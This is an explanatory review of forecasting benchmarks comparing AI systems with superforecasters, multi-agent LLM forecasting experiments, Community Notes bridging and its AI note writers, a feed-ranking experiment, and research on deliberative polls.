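ForecastBench, another benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for its top 2% of forecasters each season. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment, a company built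 around superforecasters, has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same limitation.

ForecastBench also has a version of the copying problem, because it gives entrants the current market price on questions drawn from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they were shown and that none had reliably beaten it. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their parity on those questions may partly reflect that both stayed near a good estimate they had been given. FutureEval's contest with live experts and hidden forecasts is better evidence, and it supports much the same conclusion, that the best AI systems, taken together, are now about as accurate as a team of expert humans on questions that resolve within a few months.

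### Discussion and coordination between AI forecasters

Several models working together might forecast better than one. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) compared five ways of organising the work on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. They used only Claude Opus 4.6 and chose questions that resolved after its training data ended. The agents could look up each market's description and price history but could not search the web.

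In the "independent" arrangement, three copies forecast separately and the software combined their answers. In the "debate" arrangement, three copies debated as a group for two rounds. In the "consensus" arrangement, the copies revised their forecasts until they were within five percentage points of one another or had used three rounds. A "pipeline" passed the question from a researcher to an analyst to a forecaster, and an "orchestrator" split it among specialists and merged their reports. The Brier scores below use the more common scale from 0 to 1, on which lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

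| Arrangement | Brier score | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Independent | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |
| Market price | 0.152 | – | – |

Debate used more than twice as many tokens as independent forecasting and still scored worse, so a shortage of computation can't explain its result. The pipeline's small lead is harder to interpret because the pipeline used 3.6 times as many tokens as the independent copies. No difference between arrangements is statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, including the clearest one, the poor score of consensus. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming a gap as small as that between debate and independent forecasting would take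 about 2,000 questions.

They also split each Brier score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Debate and independent forecasting had the same calibration error, 0.020, but debate had lower resolution (0.100 compared with 0.110), and consensus had the lowest (0.094). This would fit agents talking one another out of unusual forecasts that were right, but the estimates are rough because each probability band had only about ten questions.

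All of those agents were copies of one model. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) compared groups of copies with mixed groups on 202 Metaculus questions. Each group of three shared forecasts and reasons in a single round of debate, and the researchers scored the group's median forecast before and after. They used log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

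| Group | Before sharing | After sharing | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three different models, same background facts | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models, different facts each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies, same background facts | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies, different facts each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4%, while copies stayed the same or got slightly worse. Since the copies also had a second attempt at each question, extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. But only one of the four changes is statistically significant, and it would not remain so after adjusting for the four tests. The study also can't show whether models benefit from pooling different facts, because the background facts didn't improve the forecasts even when a model had all of them.

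*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) found a clearer benefit from discussion. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forecast 44 events at the 2026 football World Cup, then met in groups of three in a simulated chat room and tried to agree. For each event, the models made 12 independent forecasts and four group forecasts. The average of the group forecasts was more accurate than the average of the independent ones on 31 of the 44 events. The group average was also statistically indistinguishable from Polymarket's prices, although the models had no news from the previous year.

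Some of that gain could come from greater confidence rather than better insight. The researchers scored the probability that each source gave to the market's favourite, and favourites won 35 of the 44 events. A forecaster who gave every favourite 70% instead of 60% would have improved their Brier score from 0.20 to 0.17 without knowing anything more about football. If discussion mainly made the models more confident in the favourite, a formula that pushed the independent average away from 50% might have done as well.

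Google's model, forecasting alone, was more accurate than the groups that held discussions. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues respond that nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best, because a different one did best in another of their tasks. That defence is fair for a new kind of question but weaker in forecasting, where resolved questions build up a track record. The Good Judgment Project got much of its accuracy from using such records. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tested groups made of copies of one model in two other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and rating research papers, and discussion did not improve those groups' results.

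Taking the median forecast of a few good forecasters, without any discussion, also works well. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while the medians of teams of two to ten leading bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. For a designer with a fixed budget, discussion is therefore useful only if it beats the median of a few strong, different models. So far, the gains from discussion are small and limited to mixed groups, and none of these three studies gave the methods they compared equal computation.

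### Questions that never resolve

All of this evidence depends on outcomes that arrive soon enough to score. Half of the Good Judgment Project's questions lasted less than about three months, and the questions in the spring FutureEval tournament resolved within five months. Atanasov and colleagues point out that questions about the effects of climate change or the rise of a disruptive technology may resolve only in the distant future. Many of the questions people most want to debate never resolve.

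Breaking such a question into forecasts makes part of it possible to score. Nobody can score the claim that a city ought to ban cars from its centre, but forecasters can predict whether a ban would cut pollution by a fifth within two years. Comparing the two options requires one forecast of pollution with the ban and another without it, and only one can be scored because the city will either pass the ban or not. People who agree on every forecast can also still disagree about whether cleaner air is worth the inconvenience.

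Atanasov and colleagues suggest judging people by their updating habits when outcomes are too far off. This is a reasonable way to spot talent, since the habits predicted accuracy on questions outside the set used to measure them. Rewarding people for these habits would probably fail, because someone who knew that small, frequent updates earned points could split one large revision into five small ones. Participants in the project had no financial reason to fake the pattern, since it paid them for taking part and not for how they updated.

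A platform could instead trust people or models on unresolvable questions according to their record on resolvable ones. This assumes that skill carries over between subjects, which it may not. The World Cup researchers found that Google's model was the most accurate of the three at forecasting football but the least accurate at predicting which research papers a conference had accepted.

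## Ranking by agreement between opposed groups

Bridging ranks content by approval from people who usually disagree, rather than by total approval. The rationale is that support from both sides is less likely to come from one side's bias. Unlike forecast scoring, bridging doesn't need a known outcome to check against.

The best-known example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under the post only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

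### How Community Notes scores a note

Raters choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The software then searches for the numbers that best reproduce everyone's ratings in this equation:

predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who are generous to every note. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the software infers from who tends to agree with whom, without anyone labelling them. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that these numbers line up closely with left and right. If a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive, and the software attributes part of the approval to shared politics. The note term is the approval left over, which is used as the note's score.

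Suppose the general mean is 0.5 and ten equally generous people rate three notes. Eight raters are on the left, with a viewpoint of −1, and two are on the right, with a viewpoint of +1.

| Note | Average from the left | Average from the right | Overall average | Note viewpoint | Note term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loved by the left only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Liked by both sides | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
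| Loved by both sides | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

An ordinary average would put the first note above the second. Bridging reverses them, because the first note's viewpoint explains all of its support.

When Twitter published the algorithm in 2022, a note needed a score of 0.40 to appear, and only the third note would reach it. X has since added other checks. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, one blocks notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines, even if most of those ratings are positive. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note also needs about ten ratings in practice.

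The need for ratings comes partly from the fitting method, which pulls every note's score towards zero. The pull is the same however many ratings a note has, so it most affects notes with few. If it had the weight of three ratings, a note that deserved 0.50 would score 0.31 after five ratings and 0.40 after twelve. Earlier notes collect more ratings, as Li and Bakker point out, so bridging doesn't remove the early-answer advantage.

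### Rating before writing

In 2022 Twitter began requiring new contributors to rate other people's notes before writing their own. They start with a Rating Impact of zero and need to reach five. The score rises when their rating of a note matches its eventual status and falls when it doesn't.

Twitter later extended the rule to existing contributors. In a statement reproduced in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, the company said the rule had greatly increased average note quality but gave no figures. Even if quality did rise, the rule could have worked by teaching people what a good note looks like or by keeping out those who wouldn't make the effort.

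The rule also gives newcomers a reason to guess the verdict instead of stating their own view. Someone who correctly spots an error that most raters miss loses points for it.

### Accuracy, sharing and delay

The notes that X displays seem accurate, at least on COVID-19 and vaccines. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, cite a study by Allen and colleagues that found 97% of the notes it examined on these topics entirely accurate. There are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, so notes on breaking news may be less accurate.

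Most proposed notes never appear on X; Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* puts the visible share at 10.9%. Many of the rest have too few ratings. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten they effectively need. Notes on divisive subjects also appear less often. R Street Institute found that between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 5.7% of human-written notes on politics and 11.2% of those on celebrities and entertainment. A filter that requires agreement across party lines would produce this gap even if political notes were just as good as the others, though they may be worse on average.

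Notes that get a verdict receive it a median of about six hours after they are written. By then the post may have done most of its spreading. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that a note reduces reposts by 46% after it appears, but by only 11% to 12% over the post's whole life. If a 46% cut in later reposts removes 11.5% of the total, only about a quarter of the reposts would have come after the note (0.115 / 0.46 = 0.25).

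This is the clearest measured drawback of any slow filter covered so far, although part of the delay is the time it takes someone to notice the post and write a note. Displaying every note immediately would also have a drawback, because readers would see the unhelpful ones. Of the human-written notes that reached a verdict in R Street Institute's data, raters judged 31.5% unhelpful.

A better scoring method might shorten the wait. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the model gives every rater equal influence over a note's score after accounting for ideology. They propose a version intended to need fewer ratings and be harder to manipulate.

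### Notes written by AI and rated by people

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. X opened the system to AI writers on those terms in September 2025. In an early count, Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By June 2026, one program, the Community Writer built by Miller's team, wrote 52% of the notes that raters approved for display.

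The number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Much of this seems to be new coverage, since 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no human-written note. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, objects that power over the system is passing from a community of users to a handful of people who run bots.

The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to earn a displayed note. Language models then research those posts and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. After a note goes up, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail. This saves volunteers' time, and the program's notes used only 22% of all ratings. But when its confidence is high enough, the program deletes a note after three or four ratings, so the first few raters can cause it to delete a note that later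 raters might have liked.

AI notes do well with raters. In R Street Institute's data, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human ones. Some of this gap could come from differences in the posts each group wrote about, because X offers AI writers posts that users have already questioned. Deleting weak notes before they get a verdict would also raise a writer's approval rate.

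Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison, between 1,614 notes that their AI program wrote from November 2025 to January 2026 and 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1% compared with 18.0%), but the AI notes were usually submitted later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher (0.21 compared with 0.18).

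Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

AI writers also have to earn their place. Before its notes go to raters, a new AI account must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. Its daily limit then depends on

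hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

with an exception for undecided notes that few people have rated. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. This rewards the people who run the bots. The Community Writer goes further, because one of its models was trained on data about which notes people had found helpful. Bridging then has more than a selection effect, since it shapes what the model writes in the first place. The model could learn to write what both sides will accept, which is usually but not always what is true. Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed and views, but did not check the notes' accuracy.

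Since February 2026, X has also used its Grok model to draft "collaborative notes", which volunteers rate and suggest changes to. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes and 211,850 pieces of feedback. Revision generally made the notes more helpful, especially when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. Yet X displayed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and those that reached a verdict took longer to do so. De and colleagues identify a shortage of ratings as a main cause. The system treats each revision as a new note, so an improved version may need new raters.

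### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Community Notes applies bridging to corrections. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested related ideas on whole social media feeds. The researchers recruited Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. The sample consists of the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. Each person was randomly assigned to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, and the experiment ran for about six months around the 2024 presidential election.

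The table gives each ranker's effect in standard deviations, with asterisks marking results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | User experience | News knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, identity attacks and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.028 |
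| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of either party | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.019 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a model predicted both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 |
| Add News | Added posts from reliable and politically varied news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.089 |

The study's public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists ten primary outcomes: mental health, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, polarization, empathy between parties, political knowledge, meaningful connections online, other experiences online, negative emotions and social media use. Stray and colleagues later merged the two measures of online experience. When they pooled the results for all five rankers, three outcomes changed: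 polarization, user experience and time spent on the platforms.

Polarization, meaning how much more people like their own party than the other, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth towards the two parties averaged about 40 points on a 100-point scale and shrank by about 1.5, although this change was not significant on its own at the 5% level. User experience worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

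The polarization result has a p-value of about 0.02, so it would not remain significant after a simple correction for testing ten outcomes, although the worsening of user experience would. The polarization result still has some support, because all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction and an earlier experiment on X found a similar drop of 2.1 points.

The experiment was mainly about how people feel towards opponents, not whether they believe true things. Four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarization. The news quiz came closest to testing true belief, by asking participants to judge whether five recent headlines were real or altered. None of the rankers significantly improved quiz scores, including Add News, which was designed to do so.

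Diverse Approval most resembles Community Notes, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarization, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that it was worse than the others. Its approval ratings came from a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rather than from people. The model rated from 1 to 5 how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, and a post needed at least 3 from both. The researchers did not systematically check these ratings against the views of real partisans, so the weak result may be due more to inaccurate ratings than to bridging itself.

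The study could not measure incentive effects either. Only the participants' own feeds changed, so people who wrote posts had no new reason to appeal to both sides. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking.

### Agreement among AI models

Having several AI models rate each note would remove the wait for volunteers. But bridging relies on raters with opposing biases. If a left-leaning person and a right-leaning person both approve of a note, neither side's politics easily explains their agreement. Two models from different companies, however, may agree because they learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

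If every rater has the same viewpoint, the product of rater and note viewpoints in the scoring equation is the same for all of them, so the software can't separate a shared bias from quality. The note's score then mostly reflects average approval, as in ordinary vote ranking.

Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Those models are now old, but the trend gives no reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

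Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, an answer they agreed on would be wrong about 2% of the time. If instead half of each model's errors fell on questions the other also got wrong, and both gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, a shared answer would be wrong about 8% of the time. Agreement would still be useful evidence, but a designer who assumed independence would underestimate the error rate of shared answers by a factor of about four.

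The Community Writer allows a rough comparison between models' approval and people's. In June 2026, on the largest set of posts it handled, its AI filters rejected most drafts and passed notes on 8,981 posts. Human raters then approved a note on 10.5% of those posts. Passing several AI filters is therefore far from winning agreement across political lines, although many of the unapproved notes probably got too few ratings, so people did not necessarily dislike them.

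Opposed people can share errors too, such as a popular myth that both parties believe, but they have the advantage of years of ratings that show who disagrees and how often. A designer could build a similar record for AI models by testing them on questions with known answers, then give more weight to agreement between models that rarely make the same mistakes. The forecasting results for mixed teams suggest that some differences between models are useful. But questions about values have no answer key, and a panel of models can't show that people who disagree would accept the result.

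## Deliberative polls and what they change

Bridging uses ratings to estimate what people who usually disagree would all accept. A deliberative poll brings such people together to discuss an issue, then asks each person privately for an opinion.

### From first survey to last

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the method in the 1980s. One of the larger American examples is America in One Room, which took place in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how it worked:

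1. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters from around the country. Before seeing any materials, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).
2. They received a briefing with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked it.
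3. The organisers randomly divided them into groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Moderators, who had been trained to hide their own views, tried to get through the arguments on both sides. There was no show of hands.
4. Each group agreed on questions and put them to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Groups could also send factual questions to neutral fact-checkers.
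5. Just before leaving, each participant confidentially answered the original questionnaire again.

Participants in a deliberative poll gain nothing by speaking first or winning an argument. Where organisers pay them, the fee doesn't depend on what they say. At a poll in New Haven, Connecticut, for example, everyone who completed the final questionnaire got $200. The designers do hope to give participants an incentive to think more. One voter among millions has little reason to study a trade agreement, but someone who expects to discuss it with 12 other people has more.

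Participants in a deliberative poll also hear one another's reasons but never see a tally of opinions, whereas forums usually present both. This makes it harder for participants to follow the majority, though they can often guess what it thinks. The poll then counts their individual judgements with equal weight. Citizens' juries and assemblies, by contrast, work towards a joint recommendation, which gives their members a reason to bargain.

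A weekend can leave little time to discuss each proposal. The Dallas participants covered five issues in 90-minute sessions. If each issue had one small-group session, the groups had under ten minutes per proposal, or less than a minute for each person to speak.

### America in One Room

NORC also recruited a control group of 844 voters, who answered essentially the same questionnaires without the briefing or the discussions. Their opinions hardly changed. Many of the participants' opinions changed a lot, as these average ratings show.

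| Proposal | Republicans, before → after | Democrats, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 7.5 → 5.7 | 1.9 → 1.8 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
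| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized, meaning that most members of the two parties took opposite sides and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme rating on its side. The parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26. The change was statistically significant relative to the control group on 20 of them, counting the trade agreement, where the gap didn't shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favor. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals, where they usually disagreed less to begin with.

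On all 26 proposals, people who started at 0 or 10 also moved toward the middle. Some of that would happen anyway, since someone at the end of a scale can only move one way, but the movement was still significant compared with the control group.

Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. On a 100-point scale, the gap between their feelings for their own party and the other shrank by 10 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, relative to the control group. The feed-ranking experiments in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge shrank a similar gap by about 1.5 points. The Dallas figures, however, come from a survey that people completed at the end of a weekend together.

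The changes in policy opinion mostly didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the 26 polarized proposals into a single left–right score and surveyed the participants and the control group again ten months later. Participants had moved a good part of the way back to their original positions, and their remaining change was no greater than the control group's.

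In October 2020, a year after the event, participants planned to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the gap to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their political opinions worth hearing, and had become better at naming the parties that controlled the House and Senate.

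It's hard to say how much of the 28-point lead the weekend caused, because some of it may reflect earlier differences between the groups. Predictions based on participants' characteristics and opinions before the event were close to the actual votes for most people. The unexpected support for Biden came mainly from people whose policy views were slightly left of centre. The explanation also assumes that no unmeasured factor influenced both people's engagement and their votes.

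The researchers argue that the return to earlier opinions doesn't undermine the poll's purpose, which is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That's reasonable if a government wants advice on a decision it is about to make. But people may have changed back because they went home to one-sided news and forgot good arguments, or because the company and mood of the weekend had moved them more than the arguments did. The follow-up surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

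### Briefing, experts and discussion

A deliberative poll combines reading, expert panels and conversation, and organisers want to know which of these they need. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, tested this at the 2002 New Haven poll. The 132 participants in the analysis considered whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Half the small groups discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue-sharing first. Everyone answered the survey again between the two sessions, when each half had read about both issues but discussed only one.

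The discussion sessions produced most of the change in opinion on revenue-sharing. The researchers measured support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over local control on a scale from −1 to 1. Support rose by 0.31 among people who had just discussed revenue-sharing and fell by 0.01 among people who had just discussed the airport. After the second group discussed revenue-sharing, its support rose by 0.32.

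Opinion on the airport moved by only 0.11 over the whole poll. Nearly all of that change came before the second session, and the people who had discussed the airport did not move significantly more than those who hadn't. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people already had firm views on the issue. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and seven on revenue-sharing. Their explanation is plausible, but an experiment with two issues can't confirm it.

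Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, ran a larger test in Tanzania, which had recently discovered natural gas. They surveyed 2,001 adults and showed 702 of them, chosen at random, a balanced half-hour video about ways to use the gas. They invited a random 401 of the viewers to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam with small-group discussions and expert panels, and 370 came. Some weeks later, they surveyed everyone's opinions again by phone.

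The video alone didn't significantly change opinion on any of the five policy questions. People who were also invited to the event became more supportive of selling gas abroad and of spending the revenue on health and education, and less supportive of handing it out as cash, each by about 0.3 standard deviations. Their support for government transparency rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Support for spending the revenue now rather than saving it started and stayed high.

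Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation, not information, caused the changes. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because people at the event also got far more information than a half-hour video contains. The New Haven experiment has a similar limit, since each session included both small-group discussion and an expert panel. The two studies show that a briefing alone often changes little, but not that people need to talk to one another.

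Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), a team outside Stanford, came closer to isolating the effect of conversation in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*. They randomly assigned people to one of three online activities about immigration policy. Some discussed it by text chat in groups of two to nine, for 45 to 60 minutes. Others worked alone through the same videos and trade-offs, and had to spend a minimum time on each screen before moving on. A control group could see the same material but was free to skip it. The analysis covers 402 people.

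| Gain over the control set, in percentage points | Group discussion | Guided thinking alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with the session | 10 | 4 |
| Belief that one had learned or changed one's mind | 9 | 5 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 9 | 3 |
| Correct answers on a factual quiz | 4 | 7 |

Discussion did significantly better on the first three measures. On the quiz, people who had worked alone scored slightly higher, though chance could explain the difference. Discussion therefore made people feel they had learned more, but there was no sign that they had. The chats took place at set times, which suited some people better than others, so the people who completed them differed somewhat from those who completed the solo task. The researchers reweighted the data to make the groups comparable. They didn't compare shifts in policy opinion, which leaves open whether discussion changes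 opinions more than guided thinking does.

### Which arguments move people

If deliberation works as its advocates hope, people should respond to good reasons and not just to whichever side talks more. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in the transcripts of a 2021 online poll, where 617 people from 38 American colleges discussed political reform, the economy and climate. A language model labelled 6,232 statements by whether they supported the proposal, how far they backed up their point with examples or anecdotes, and how new their content was to the discussion.

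Opinion moved towards the view the group had voiced. If the average statement in one room was half a point more supportive than in another, on a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (supportive), the first room's average opinion rose about 0.8 points more on the 0–10 scale. The difference grew to about 1.04 points when the first room's statements also scored one point higher for justification, on a scale from 1 to 5. New arguments did not appear more persuasive than familiar ones, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

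This evidence is correlational, so participants might have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then argued for their new views. But people who said nothing about a proposal also moved towards the view they heard, by about three-quarters as much. Because the organisers assigned rooms at random, the silent members' reactions to the briefing shouldn't match those of the people who spoke. That makes it more likely that the discussion influenced them, although some may have stayed silent because others were already making their point.

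The finding is weaker evidence about argument quality than it may seem, because a statement earned a high justification score by including examples or anecdotes, whether or not they were true or typical. A vivid story about one family's medical bills could score well and still mislead participants about health costs in general.

### Group polarization and unequal influence

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that discussion tends to push groups towards a more extreme version of what they already thought, because a group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side and its members shift their views to keep up with one another. Deliberative polls use balanced briefings and randomly mixed groups to try to prevent one-sided arguments, and confidential answers to try to stop members from shifting to keep up with the group.

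Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, checked whether this works, using 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and defined

polarization = (average after − average before) × side

where side is +1 if the group began above the midpoint and −1 if it began below. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 has polarized by 0.1, and one that moves from 0.6 to 0.5 has moderated by the same amount. They found no regular polarization and, if anything, slight moderation. In Tanzania, where chance gave some groups stronger majorities than others, the initial majority had no detectable effect on how individuals changed their minds.

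Evidence from outside the Stanford method is similar. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) studied a 2010 event at which nearly 3,000 Americans in 19 cities discussed the federal budget at randomly assigned tables. The effects of table companions didn't fit Sunstein's prediction. People who thought their discussion was well informed were the most likely to accept policies that went against their original leanings. But the result depends on a fairly elaborate statistical model. When the researchers used a simpler one, none of the effects remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

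This doesn't refute Sunstein's argument, which applies most clearly to like-minded people talking without structure. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization, in which about as many found that deliberation increased polarization as found that it decreased it. It is reasonable to conclude that moderated discussion in mixed groups usually avoids increasing polarization.

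Deliberation doesn't always produce agreement. In a 2022 online poll about the metaverse, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, opinions became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions. Goyal's team also checked, for every pair of participants, whether the one who was more favorable before the discussion was still more favorable afterwards. The results imply that about 38% of pairs switched order, compared with 35% in a control group that only took the survey twice. Discussion reshuffled opinions on nearly every question, but the control group showed nearly as much switching without it, presumably because people don't always give the same answer twice.

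Another worry is that confident, educated or wealthy participants will persuade the others. Earlier research on meetings about oil money in São Tomé and Príncipe found that the group leaders largely determined the results. The Tanzanian organisers told facilitators to stay passive and assigned them to groups at random. Participants there did not move towards the views of their facilitator, of men or of richer members. Luskin's team likewise found no general movement towards the initial opinions of men or of better-educated and richer participants. Where such movement does occur, its cause is unclear, because a group might follow its better-educated members for their status or for their knowledge of the subject.

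### Who attends

A random sample is no longer random when most of the people in it don't attend. In New Haven, interviewers reached 1,032 people, and 133 (about 13%) attended. A third of the participants had been to graduate school, compared with 22% of those who were interviewed but didn't come and 12% of the voting population. The final survey might therefore show what unusually educated people, rather than the public, would conclude after a weekend's discussion.

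Organisers can reduce self-selection by making attendance easier. In Tanzania they paid for travel and accommodation, and 92% of those invited came. In the follow-up study of America in One Room, participants and controls held similar views at the start of people who strongly disagreed with them, and gave similar answers to five of seven political knowledge questions. This makes it less likely that the Dallas event attracted only unusually open-minded voters, though surveys can't measure everything that makes someone willing to spend a long weekend discussing policy.

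### Knowledge, agreement and truth

Participants learn facts. In New Haven, the share of correct answers on eight factual questions rose from 37% to 59%. Before the second session, people who had discussed revenue-sharing in the first session had improved by 40 percentage points on the two questions about it, compared with 6 points for those who had discussed the airport. In Tanzania, the video alone raised scores on a quiz about natural gas by 0.13 standard deviations, and the video and event together raised them by more than 0.3.

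But these quizzes mostly test whether people have learned what the organisers already knew. The quiz in Minozzi's experiment, for example, used only facts from the materials that everybody received. A higher score shows that participants were better informed when they gave their opinions, which is useful, but not that they drew the right conclusion from the facts.

Deliberation can also help people agree on what they disagree about. Suppose a third of voters rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no option beats both of the others. This can't happen if everyone ranks the options along one shared line, such as from less sharing of tax revenue to more, and likes each option less the further it is from their favorite. In New Haven, the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted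 a single line rose from 52% to 80% on revenue-sharing. That makes a majority vote more meaningful, but people who share a line can still all favor the wrong option.

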